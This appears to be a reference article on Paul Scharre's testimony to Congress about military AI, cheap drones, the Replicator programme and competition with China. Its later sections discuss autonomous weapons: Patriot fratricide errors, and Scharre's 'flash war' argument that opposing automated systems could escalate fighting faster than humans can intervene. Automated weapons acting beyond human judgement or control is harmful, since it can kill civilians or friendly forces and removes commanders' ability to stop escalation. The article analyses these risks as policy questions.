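# Paul Scharre's Testimony to Congress on Military AI and Competition with China

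## Who Paul Scharre is and when he testified

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger who writes about robotics, artificial intelligence (AI) and war. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on national security. Since 2015 he has testified at least six times to the House and Senate armed services committees, which write the yearly defence policy law. He wants the military to buy commercial technology faster and to field cheap drones in large numbers. He also wants people to keep exercising judgement over the use of force, and the United States to protect its lead in computing power while managing the dangers of advanced AI. Much of his thinking on autonomous weapons and AI safety appears in his books, reports and interviews rather than his testimony.

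### From the Rangers to CNAS

Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that serves the head of the Pentagon. He led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *Paul Scharre*, an undated biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action.

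His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about such weapons, and his second, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about AI as a source of national power. Discussions of that subject use some specialized terms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model and, by extension, the chips that perform it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

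In January 2018, Representative James Langevin asked Scharre, as someone who had worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, how existing policy affected investment in new technology. Scharre answered that the Defense Department had ad hoc policies for a few things, including autonomous weapons, but no general way of settling the questions that a new technology raises (House Armed Services Committee, *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies*, 2019). He thought the biggest gap was in human enhancement, such as drugs that improve a soldier's performance. He said nobody in the department was responsible for approving either the research or the use.

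### How a hearing works

A committee invites a small panel of witnesses, and each files a written statement that goes into the record in full and is usually longer than the spoken opening. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Future of Warfare* (2016), the transcript of Scharre's first hearing, Senator John McCain enters all four witnesses' statements into the record. The written and spoken versions can differ a good deal. On 30 January 2018, Scharre spoke for a few minutes, while his written statement ended with a list of 27 investments, from bombers to helmets, that he did not read out.

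After the opening statements, the chair asks questions, followed by the senior member of the other party and then the remaining members in turn. Each member gets about five minutes. Witnesses answer without a script and in front of one another. These exchanges contain some of the most useful material, because witnesses who agreed in their written testimony may disagree when answering a follow-up question.

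The armed services committees matter because they write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defence policy and authorises spending each year. Witnesses have no vote on the act and can only give members arguments, but a single member can get a rule into it. Representative Doug Lamborn told the witnesses on 9 January 2018 that the previous year's act included his ban on buying satellite communications that rely on Chinese-made satellites or parts. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for limits on military AI in the act for fiscal year 2027.

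| Date | Committee | Hearing title | His post at CNAS | Fellow witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2015 | Senate Armed Services | The Future of Warfare | Senior fellow; director, 20YY Future of Warfare Initiative | Keith Alexander, former director of the National Security Agency; Bryan Clark, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments; Peter Singer, New America |
| 15 March 2017 | Senate Armed Services, Airland subcommittee | Future of All Arms Warfare in the 21st Century (title of his statement) | Senior fellow; director, Future of Warfare Initiative | Not established |
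| 9 January 2018 | House Armed Services, Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee | China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies | Senior fellow; director, Technology and National Security Program | Dean Cheng, Heritage Foundation; William Carter, Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| 30 January 2018 | House Armed Services | Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare | Same | Thomas Mahnken, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments; Jim Thomas, Telemus Group |
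| 19 October 2023 | House Armed Services, technology subcommittee | Not established | Executive vice president | Not established |
| 12 March 2024 | Senate Armed Services | On global security challenges (subject) | Executive vice president | Not established |

Scharre was executive vice president for only the last two appearances. Senator Jack Reed introduced him by that title to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2024, and he still holds it, according to the Center for New American Security's *New Rules* (2026), the page for its yearly conference. By October 2023 the Pentagon had announced Replicator, its initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In both of these later hearings, Scharre argued for faster buying and for large numbers of drones.

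No other testimony by Scharre to either committee was found for 2019 to 2022 or for 2025 and 2026, though the list may be incomplete. He is described in the biography on the U.S.-China Commission's site as having "not previously testified before the Commission", which suggests that the biography was prepared for an upcoming hearing. No record of that hearing was found, and the commission advises Congress but is not a congressional committee.

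### Swarms and robots, 2015 and 2017

In his first testimony, *Future of Warfare*, Scharre (2015) saw a danger in the spread of precision-guided weapons similar to the one Britain had faced with machine guns. Britain had used an early machine gun, the Maxim, to help it conquer parts of Africa. By the Battle of the Somme, Germany had machine guns too, and Britain lost 20,000 men in a day. The United States used precision-guided weapons in the Gulf War of 1991, and Iraq could not counter them. These weapons had since spread, and China was building long-range missiles to hit American bases and ships.

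The way the United States bought its forces made the danger worse. Ships and aircraft had grown more expensive for decades, so it owned fewer of them, and it compensated by making each one more capable, which raised the price again. That trade was tolerable against an enemy with unguided weapons, but an enemy with accurate missiles can concentrate its fire on a few targets, and interceptors cost so much that the exchange favours the attacker. A better ship or aircraft would only concentrate more capability in fewer targets. Scharre's alternative was to spread forces out, split their functions among many machines, confuse enemy sensors with decoys, and swarm the defences with large numbers of expendable systems that coordinate with one another. His evidence that this was coming came from experiments and research programmes in the services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and included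 no example of a swarm used in combat.

He went on to describe six contests that he expected to shape later wars:

- hiding against finding
- understanding against confusion
- keeping a network running against degrading it
- hitting against intercepting
- speed of action against speed of decision
- the struggle to shape what key populations believe

In the first, he thought computing power gave the finder an edge, because a computer can combine faint signals from many sensors and whoever is hiding has to fool all of them at once. He discussed AI under the second. He described the machine intelligence of 2015 as "brittle". It beat people at narrow tasks such as chess but coped badly outside them, so he expected the best results for the foreseeable future to come from people and machines working together.

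In March 2017, Scharre applied the argument to the Air Force and the Army in *Future of All Arms Warfare in the 21st Century* (Scharre, 2017). He recommended a "high-low mix" of a few very capable systems for use against sophisticated enemies and many cheaper ones for routine work. He thought the Air Force's most significant gap was the lack of a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft. Such an aircraft could refuel in the air and stay over enemy territory far longer than a pilot can, which is necessary for finding mobile missile launchers. He thought the cheapest way to get one was to build a version of the planned B-21 bomber that could fly with or without a crew.

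Scharre said the Army lagged well behind other countries in ground robots, while Russia was already developing armed ones. He looked forward to swarms of "attritable" robots, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat, and he thought new ways of fighting with robots might matter as much as the blitzkrieg had. He also warned that small commercial drones directly threatened American soldiers and that fighter jets were the wrong tool against them.

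Early on, Scharre wanted expensive uncrewed aircraft as well as cheap drones. One was an uncrewed B-21, which would be far too expensive to treat as expendable. Swarms of cheap drones would add numbers and draw fire.

### China and the slow Pentagon, January 2018

At the first of the two House hearings in January 2018, Scharre told the subcommittee that China was second only to the United States in AI. He said that since 2014 China had produced more publications than the United States on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Chinese teams had dominated a leading image-recognition contest for two years, and China had roughly as many papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2017 as the United States. He acknowledged that the number of papers is a poor measure of quality and that Chinese researchers had less experience. William Carter, who called the race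 neck and neck, noted in his statement that American AI papers were still more widely cited.

Scharre attributed China's strength largely to its people and its government. About 730 million internet users produced data that companies could use to train their systems, and he thought they minded sharing it less than Westerners did. The government made and funded long-term plans, including one published in July 2017 for leading the world in AI by 2030. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" also made it easier to move private technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Meanwhile, barriers that the Pentagon had largely created itself kept it out of Silicon Valley. Scharre mentioned chips only briefly, as one ingredient of deep learning. In 2018 he gave data the role that he gives compute in his later work.

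When members pressed Scharre on what to do, he said the Pentagon's buying system suits an aircraft carrier, which is expensive and lasts 50 years, but is hopeless for technology that changes quickly. Companies had complained to him about red tape, delays, thin profits and officials who wanted their intellectual property. He also favoured wider powers for the committee that screens foreign investment, and perhaps reform of export controls, the government limits on selling sensitive technology abroad that now cover advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China. One option was a list of critical technologies that the executive branch would have to keep up to date.

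Dean Cheng disagreed, saying that officials have every incentive to add technologies to such a list and none to remove them, so it would grow until it stifled investment. Carter feared that any list broad enough to cover AI would severely damage the economy it was meant to protect. Scharre later asked again for more flexibility in the screening, but he did not answer the objection, which is serious for anyone who wants to control a technology with mostly civilian uses.

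Three weeks later he opened by telling the full committee that the US military was not ready for the threats it already faced. Scharre (2018), in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare*, rested this on a simulation that two CNAS colleagues, Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez, had published in June 2017. In their simulated war in the Western Pacific, a Chinese missile strike on American bases could:

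- destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground
- crater every runway at US air bases in Japan
- hit almost every major headquarters within minutes
- destroy key logistical facilities
- hit almost every US ship in port in Japan

This is one model, from Scharre's own institution, and it covers only an opening strike. But he could cite similar findings by other analysts, and his fellow witnesses agreed that the country was not ready for a war with a great power.

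He was more interested in why so little had changed, when Pentagon strategy documents had recognised the threat since 2001. He did not blame a lack of money. Between 2001 and 2008, the Navy's base budget grew by 22% after inflation and the Air Force's by 27%, while the number of combat ships fell by 10% and the number of combat aircraft by 20%. The Army spent over $18 billion on one modernisation programme, Future Combat Systems, and got little from it.

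He first blamed a slow and cautious buying system. Troops in Iraq had urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles, but the request sat in the Pentagon for two years until the Secretary of Defense took it up himself. Scharre said hundreds and possibly thousands of people died because of the delay. Old programmes were hard to cancel because they had a Pentagon office, a contractor and jobs in congressional districts behind them, while new ideas had no such support. Parts of the military also resisted machines that would take over fighting roles. The Navy was building an uncrewed carrier aircraft as a tanker, even though an uncrewed strike aircraft could stay up for 10 to 20 hours or more with refuelling.

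He recommended that the Pentagon stop pursuing great technological leaps, buy what mature technology could deliver soon, and keep its experiments separate from its purchases. AI appears in the list of 27 investments mainly as a way to sift data and flag items for human analysts.

The new National Defense Strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism. During questions in the House Armed Services Committee's *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018), Scharre rejected that order. He said terrorists had killed 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 and still threatened Americans directly, whereas Taiwan and Ukraine were American interests but not American territory. Mahnken and Thomas both thought war with a great power was the most consequential threat. When the chairman, Mac Thornberry, said he was confused, Scharre explained that he wanted to prepare for both and objected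 only to demoting terrorism, and that preparing for China or Russia cost much more.

### Who pays CNAS

Both January 2018 statements carry the same funding note, in which CNAS declares that it "retains sole editorial control over its ideas, projects, and productions" and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. CNAS also says it does not lobby or speak for any outside interest and takes foreign money only for genuine research. The House disclosure form of 9 January nevertheless lists Scharre as a representative of CNAS, while it lists Cheng as an individual.

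House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal contracts and payments from foreign governments for the current year and the two before. The CNAS list for 2015 to 2017 includes several Pentagon offices. Its largest single item is a $594,214 subcontract from the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation. Taiwan's representative office in the United States paid $640,000 over the three years. Entries for Japan's government and embassy total about $759,000, much of it for studies of China's navy and the defence of the East China Sea. Both governments have an obvious interest in the United States arming itself against China.

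The House rule does not cover gifts from companies. CNAS lists its donors on its website, and the usual worry is about the defence and technology firms among them, which stand to gain when a respected witness tells Congress to buy more drones, software or missiles. CNAS responds by pointing to its policy on editorial control. The policy answers the charge that donors dictate what analysts write, but it leaves open whether money affects which subjects a think tank studies.

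The hearing records contain no evidence that a donor influenced Scharre's testimony, and his advice would have both hurt and helped the big contractors. He asked Congress to cancel older weapons programmes, which would have lost those firms business. In the same statement he asked it to buy the B-21 at the maximum rate, build more Virginia-class submarines and order more long-range missiles.

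## The case for faster buying and cheap drones in large numbers

In his latest appearance, in March 2024, Scharre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon has to buy new technology much faster because most of it now comes from companies. In his previous appearance, five months earlier, he told a House subcommittee that the Replicator drone programme would test whether the Pentagon could do so. Replicator missed its target, and the Pentagon has since folded it into a far larger drone programme that Congress may not fund.

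### Why the Pentagon has to buy from companies

In *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change*, Scharre (2024) writes that the Defense Department accounted for 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960, which let it bet on a technology and force everyone else to respond. Today its share is 3%. Companies took over much of the research the federal government used to fund, and other countries caught up, so the American share of world research and development spending fell from nearly 70% to 30%.

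A bigger research budget would not restore the Pentagon's old position. Scharre estimated that even if the Pentagon tripled its spending, 90% of innovation would still happen outside the defence sector. The arithmetic is right, since tripling the Pentagon's 3% share of research spending gives 9%, but it measures spending rather than innovation and averages over very different fields. Torpedoes have no civilian market, so the Pentagon still has to pay for torpedo research itself. The argument is strongest for software, sensors, networks and small drones, which companies develop for civilian customers anyway.

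China's forces can draw on commercial technology too. In 2018 the PLA set up a group in Shenzhen to bring it in, and some Chinese commentators compared the group to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies. Scharre therefore thought the advantage would go to whichever military adopted new technology faster. He thought the Pentagon was too slow, a complaint he had also made in 2018. He credited the Defense Innovation Unit and similar offices with real successes, but said they had mostly solved one-off problems on a small scale, in a department that spends $800 billion a year.

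### The growth of computing

To show how fast commercial technology was moving, Scharre said that the computing hardware used to train leading AI systems had grown ten billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. He pointed out that missiles had not become ten billion times faster over that time. He wanted the Pentagon to invest in fields that grow about this fast.

His two figures are not quite consistent. Ten-billionfold growth in 14 years takes about 33 doublings, or one every five months. Doubling every six months would give 28 doublings, or about 270-millionfold growth. The difference hardly affects his comparison with Moore's law, the old rule that chip performance doubles every two years. Over the same 14 years, Moore's law gives seven doublings, or 128-fold growth.

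Scharre's source, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), measured the number of calculations used in training, not the amount of hardware. A company can raise that number by buying more chips, buying better ones or running them for longer. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022 across notable AI systems. For the largest systems, it doubled about every ten months from late 2015 onwards, though they had fewer than 20 of these and thought the slowdown might be noise.

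Their trend line for all systems rises about 60-million-fold over those 12 years. Comparing a typical system of 2010 with the largest ones of 2022 gives an increase of close to a billionfold, and two more years of growth could bring that near Scharre's figure. He may have made that comparison, but he did not explain the number. The data also end in 2022, so they cannot show how fast training was growing when he testified.

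A more basic problem with the missile comparison is that it matches an input to AI systems, the calculation used to train them, with a measure of missile performance, speed. A system trained with ten billion times more calculation is not ten billion times better at spotting a tank. Scharre's figures are good evidence that companies were putting resources into AI at a pace no weapons programme could match, but little evidence of how much better a military would fight with the results.

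### A "shopping list" of technologies

Senator Reed, who chaired the March 2024 hearing, asked Scharre for his view of the Pentagon's technology strategy. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Global Security Challenges and U.S. Strategy* (2024), Scharre thought it useful that the department had named its critical technologies, but he called the list of 14 a "shopping list" rather than a set of priorities.

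Some earlier leaders had chosen, he said, but they had chosen different things. As deputy secretary, Bob Work put robotics, AI and autonomy first. Michael Griffin, as under secretary, preferred hypersonic missiles and directed energy, which includes lasers. Scharre wanted a repeatable test that Congress and industry could inspect, so that priorities would not depend on who held the job. It would ask of each technology:

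- where it is coming from
- what effect it would have in combat
- how fast it is improving

Scharre thought officials too often ignored how fast a technology was improving. Including the rate of improvement would favour computing, which he already favoured, and the result would depend heavily on the weight given to it. At the same hearing, Senator Angus King argued for lasers, saying the Navy was firing $5 million missiles at Houthi drones worth $200,000 to $300,000 when directed energy could stop them for about 50 cents a shot. A technology that improves slowly may still be the best buy if it solves an expensive problem, and Scharre did not say how his test would settle such a case.

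Scharre did not quite follow his own advice either, since his written statement recommends investing in 13 fields, from autonomy to genomics, without ranking them.

Senator Roger Wicker wanted to be sure that the focus on technology did not mean fewer ships and missiles. Scharre agreed that having too few was a major problem, although he thought what ships carry matters more than how many there are. He had proposed a solution in his House testimony the previous October.

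### Ukraine and the argument for numbers

In 2015 Scharre cited experiments to argue that cheap machines could make up for America's shrinking fleets. In *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, Scharre (2023) called the trend towards fewer, more expensive ships and aircraft a "death spiral" and warned that a war with China would cause losses on a scale the United States was not ready for. Citing the war in Ukraine, he said that similar casualties would within months leave the US Army unable to fight.

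Scharre cited an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine could sustain these losses because it replaced the drones with cheap commercial models. Russia's Orlan-10, a military reconnaissance drone, cost around $100,000, and the Ukrainians often let it fly because shooting it down would use up a scarce missile. Drones had not replaced infantry or artillery, but they made it hard for either side to gather troops for a surprise attack. Scharre was describing large numbers of cheap drones, not the self-coordinating swarms he had predicted in 2015.

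Replicator looks small compared with Ukraine's drone losses. Its goal was "multiple thousands" of systems in 18 to 24 months. At the rate Scharre quoted, 10,000 a month, Ukraine would lose 180,000 to 240,000 drones in that time. If the goal meant 5,000 systems, Ukraine would lose that many in about two weeks. But many of Ukraine's drones are short-range commercial models, while the Pentagon wanted systems for the Pacific, where distances are much greater. Losing 10,000 drones a month at the price of an Orlan-10 would cost $12 billion a year.

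When Representative Seth Moulton asked when Replicator would match Ukraine, Scharre said that was "years away" and that Replicator was not even meant to do so. He admired how Ukrainian drone operators, civilians and manufacturers worked together directly. This produced a mixed fleet that was hard to maintain, but he thought that mattered little for drones that would soon be lost.

Scharre expected the Pentagon's bureaucracy to hinder Replicator. Cheap, expendable and autonomous systems went against the way the Pentagon usually worked. Its buying system also tends to add requirements and protection to each machine, which raises the price until the Pentagon cannot afford many. Major programmes took an average of 11 years to produce something troops could use, whereas Replicator had two years.

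During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought surveillance aircraft and defences against roadside bombs quickly, but only after the Secretary of Defense stepped in, as with the mine-resistant vehicles. Large contracts also attract lawsuits. Companies' protests over JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract, wasted three and a half years, and the Pentagon then scrapped the contract.

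Scharre took encouragement from the Second World War, which the United States mobilised for and fought in six years, and from the rapid production of COVID vaccines. At the height of wartime production, the Allies built over 3.5 times as many tanks and aircraft as the Axis. The wartime example is less encouraging for a war against China, because China would probably be the side with more factories.

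### What the other witnesses said

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who had also testified beside Scharre in 2015, pressed this point. At the Replicator hearing, he said the initiative was "aiming at the wrong problem" (House Armed Services Committee, *Can It Work?*, 2024). He argued that China would be fighting close to home and could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them, so trying to match its numbers would fail. Clark wanted drones that let commanders try new tactics and keep China guessing. In a war over Taiwan, they would slow an invasion fleet while long-range missiles sank it.

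Scharre and Clark were closer than that suggests. Scharre wanted cheap drones alongside bombers and aircraft carriers, and he told the subcommittee that working out how to use a new technology is among the hardest parts of adopting it. But his written statement is mostly about producing drones and has little on what they would do in the Pacific. Clark had a more specific plan and saw a practical problem that Scharre's statement does not discuss. The Defense Innovation Unit would buy the drones and hand them to the services, which had a poor record of making their equipment work together.

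William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute liked the idea but thought the odds were "stacked against success". He said the 11-year average counts only from the start of a programme, and that getting a decision and the money takes almost eight years before that. He expected Replicator to fail unless it escaped the normal buying and budget rules.

The witnesses also disagreed about money, because the Pentagon planned to pay for Replicator out of existing funds. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, feared this would take money from missiles. Clark at first agreed that the missile budget should not be cut, but later said buying slightly fewer missiles might be worth it to get the drones started. Scharre opposed this. He said the Pentagon often cuts munitions when it needs cash quickly, which was one reason American factories were struggling to supply Ukraine. He would have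 taken the money from ground forces and older short-range aircraft, which would matter less in the Pacific.

Scharre called a drone "in many ways a flying smart phone" and said that even American-made drones depended on Chinese suppliers for parts. Nobody had a quick solution. Shortages have since slowed deliveries under Drone Dominance, a later Pentagon programme, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*.

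### What Replicator delivered

When Replicator's deadline came in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands, several current and former officials estimated, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon would not discuss the estimate, and the exact number is secret, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the figure of "hundreds" to a single former official. In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress that the initiative had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, as Responsible Statecraft reported.

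The fullest public account comes from Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a discussion held that August. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator until a couple of months earlier, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. He counted this as a success. One Army brigade had gone from no modern drones to several types within a year, and its commander found them among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing things that needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

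The budget was modest, at roughly half a billion dollars a year according to Michael O'Hanlon, who chaired the discussion. That would buy 5,000 drones at the price of an Orlan-10 and leave nothing for anything else. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said that much of the effort went into software, because thousands of drones are little use to a commander who cannot control them together. She also said that the services stayed in charge of buying and just tried to do it faster. The missed deadline is consistent with Greenwalt's warning against relying on the normal system, but it does not prove that a separate system would have done better.

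Scharre's warnings about speed and quantity proved correct. He was also right that Replicator would come nowhere near Ukraine's numbers. Whether the Pentagon kept its designs simple and cheap is harder to judge because so much about them is secret. He had said the initiative needed attention from senior leaders. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who launched it, gave it that attention, but it still missed its deadline.

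Scharre never predicted that Replicator would succeed. When Senator Mark Kelly asked in March 2024 whether it could change how the Pentagon buys, he answered that he hoped so but that it was "too early to tell". He had told the House subcommittee that the Pentagon should choose some capabilities to show off, because weapons cannot deter China if it does not know about them. The Pentagon largely ignored this advice, and some members of Congress struggled to find out what Replicator was buying.

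### A bigger programme and a new command

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. An official told Task & Purpose that the request covers all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, so not all of the money would go to new drones.

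The administration put $53.6 billion, nearly all of the request, into a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure separate from the normal defence budget. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the bill looked increasingly likely to fail, which would leave the group with $1 billion. That would be more than four times its 2026 budget, but less than 2% of what the administration wanted.

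The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, defended the request by arguing, much as Scharre does, that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. He also described a special forces unit that was using six to eight different drone systems, each requiring different skills, and he wanted to cut that to one or two. Clark had predicted a similar problem in 2023. Scharre's relaxed view of mixed fleets may suit a country replacing thousands of drones a month, but it suits a peacetime force less well.

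In mid-2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), the command is meant to fix a buying system that cannot keep up with technology, and Scharre made the same complaint about that system in both hearings.

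Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

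Scharre observed that fast buying happened only when the Secretary of Defense forced it. A permanent command could make that pressure less necessary, but for now the officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth, so the effort still depends on his attention.

### Does speed weaken testing?

Buying drones quickly leaves less time to find out whether they are safe. After the 2023 hearing, Representative Richard McCormick asked Clark and Greenwalt in writing whether the Pentagon could fully test thousands of drones within two years. Clark said yes, if much of the testing was done in computer simulations and live tests were used to check the simulations, but he thought testing could be Replicator's biggest challenge. Greenwalt said no. He wanted to give troops basic versions early and improve them based on the troops' feedback.

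McCormick did not ask Scharre this question. Scharre came closest to answering it when asked how to stop Replicator's drones from becoming large and expensive. As in 2018, he contrasted fast-changing technology with the aircraft carrier, which justifies slow and careful buying. He said Replicator should accept "good enough" drones built with existing technology, and that he would still call it a success if they had to be replaced after a few years.

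That answer is reasonable for performance, since a cheap reconnaissance drone that works poorly wastes little money, but it does not address safety. An armed drone that attacks the wrong people does the same harm whatever it cost, and a software fault may be repeated in every copy. Clark came closer to this problem at the hearing when he warned that the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons would require ways for commanders to decide whether a drone uses lethal force, and that the software for this would need work long after the drones reached the troops.

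## Autonomous weapons and AI in military decisions

In his written statements of 2023 and 2024, Scharre urges the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems and does not discuss limits on them. No senator asked him about limits at the March 2024 hearing. When Senator Kelly asked how AI should fit into national strategy, Scharre said the military had to bring it in "very quickly", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. The rules he asked for that day were labels on AI-generated content online and a law requiring people to disclose their use of bots. He makes his case for keeping people in charge of force in *Army of None* and in articles and interviews.

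### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of autonomous weapons focus on a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. *Army of None* classifies weapons by this role, as does the Pentagon, whose definitions appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Place of the person | What the weapon does | Example |
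|---|---|---|
| In the loop (semi-autonomous) | Attacks only targets that a person has selected | AMRAAM, a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen |
| On the loop (supervised) | Selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it | Aegis, the air and missile defence system on US Navy ships, in its automatic mode |
| Out of the loop (fully autonomous) | Selects and attacks targets with no further human action | Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them |

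The same weapon can move between rows. An Aegis crew can approve each shot, or switch on the automatic mode when missiles arrive faster than people can deal with them. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that countries have had defences like this since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in combat.

A person still decides to launch a Harpy drone and chooses where it will search, but does not know which radar it will hit or when. The drone can search for more than two hours, during which a great deal can change on the ground. An ordinary anti-radar missile flies for a few minutes towards a radar that its crew already knows about. Because of differences like these, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous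 a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

### Obeying the rules and getting it wrong

*Army of None* recounts how a girl of about five or six walked around the position of Scharre's sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats, apparently reporting it to Taliban fighters by radio. The law of war sets no minimum age for a combatant, so in Scharre's view her scouting made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, but a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

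A programmer could add a rule about children, but only if they had anticipated the case. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours another example, in which a drone sees someone holding an object in a dark alley. AI may well become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake, because engineers can collect pictures of both and check the answers. It is much harder to tell whether a person with a rifle is an enemy. Civilians may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Commanders also give people vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means.

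These examples show soldiers using good judgement, but not how often they do. Frightened or angry soldiers also kill people they should not, and machines feel neither fear nor anger. A fair comparison would need error rates for both soldiers and machines in real combat, which nobody has.

The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had seconds to decide and no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, so they fired, killing the jet's two airmen. In April, another Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed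 its pilot.

The person who approved the shot at the Tornado knew only what the computer displayed. In the other case, the officer thought the order would prepare the launchers, not fire them. Keeping a person in the loop therefore does little good unless that person has time, some independent information and a clear idea of what the machine is about to do.

### The "flash war" argument

Scharre's larger worry is that two machines could each work as designed and together start or widen a war. He takes the idea from the stock market, where the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points on 6 May 2010, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss.

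US regulators traced the crash partly to a large fund's program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Every program was following its instructions. The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

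The argument carries over to war in four steps:

1. Militaries gain from reacting faster than their enemies, so each has a reason to hand more decisions to machines. Scharre quotes Bob Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.
2. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how its machines will behave when they meet the enemy's.
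3. A defensive move by one side's machines may look like an attack to the other's. They respond, the exchange grows, and all of this happens too quickly for a person to step in.
4. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. War has no referee who can do that, so the fighting may escalate before either government has chosen to escalate it.

Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to control. Scharre thought something close to it might be 30 or 40 years away.

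The comparison with automated trading is weakest on speed, because trades are messages between computers, whereas weapons have to travel. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI would not change this much, and that an exchange of missiles might last several hours and even a very fast invasion would take days. That leaves leaders some time to talk, though they cannot call back a missile already in the air. The comparison fits cyberspace much better, since Russian attacks there have disabled Ukrainian systems in seconds, and Scharre expects people to give up control there first.

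Governments can also build halts into their own forces, for instance by requiring a person to approve any attack outside a defended area. This is riskier than halting trading on a stock exchange, because the enemy may keep firing. Errors are also more serious in war, because an air strike can't be undone the way exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash.

There has never been a flash war. Automated air defences have been in service for four decades and have killed friendly airmen without starting a war. But they shoot at incoming weapons and seldom face another automated system that can adapt to them, so their record is weak evidence of how two opposing swarms would behave.

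### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive that Scharre helped write says weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet this requirement by studying the situation, judging that the weapon will operate lawfully and safely there, and deciding to use it. The weapon may then select targets without a person steering it or approving each one. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers often speak of keeping humans in the loop, but that this is "not actually official US policy".

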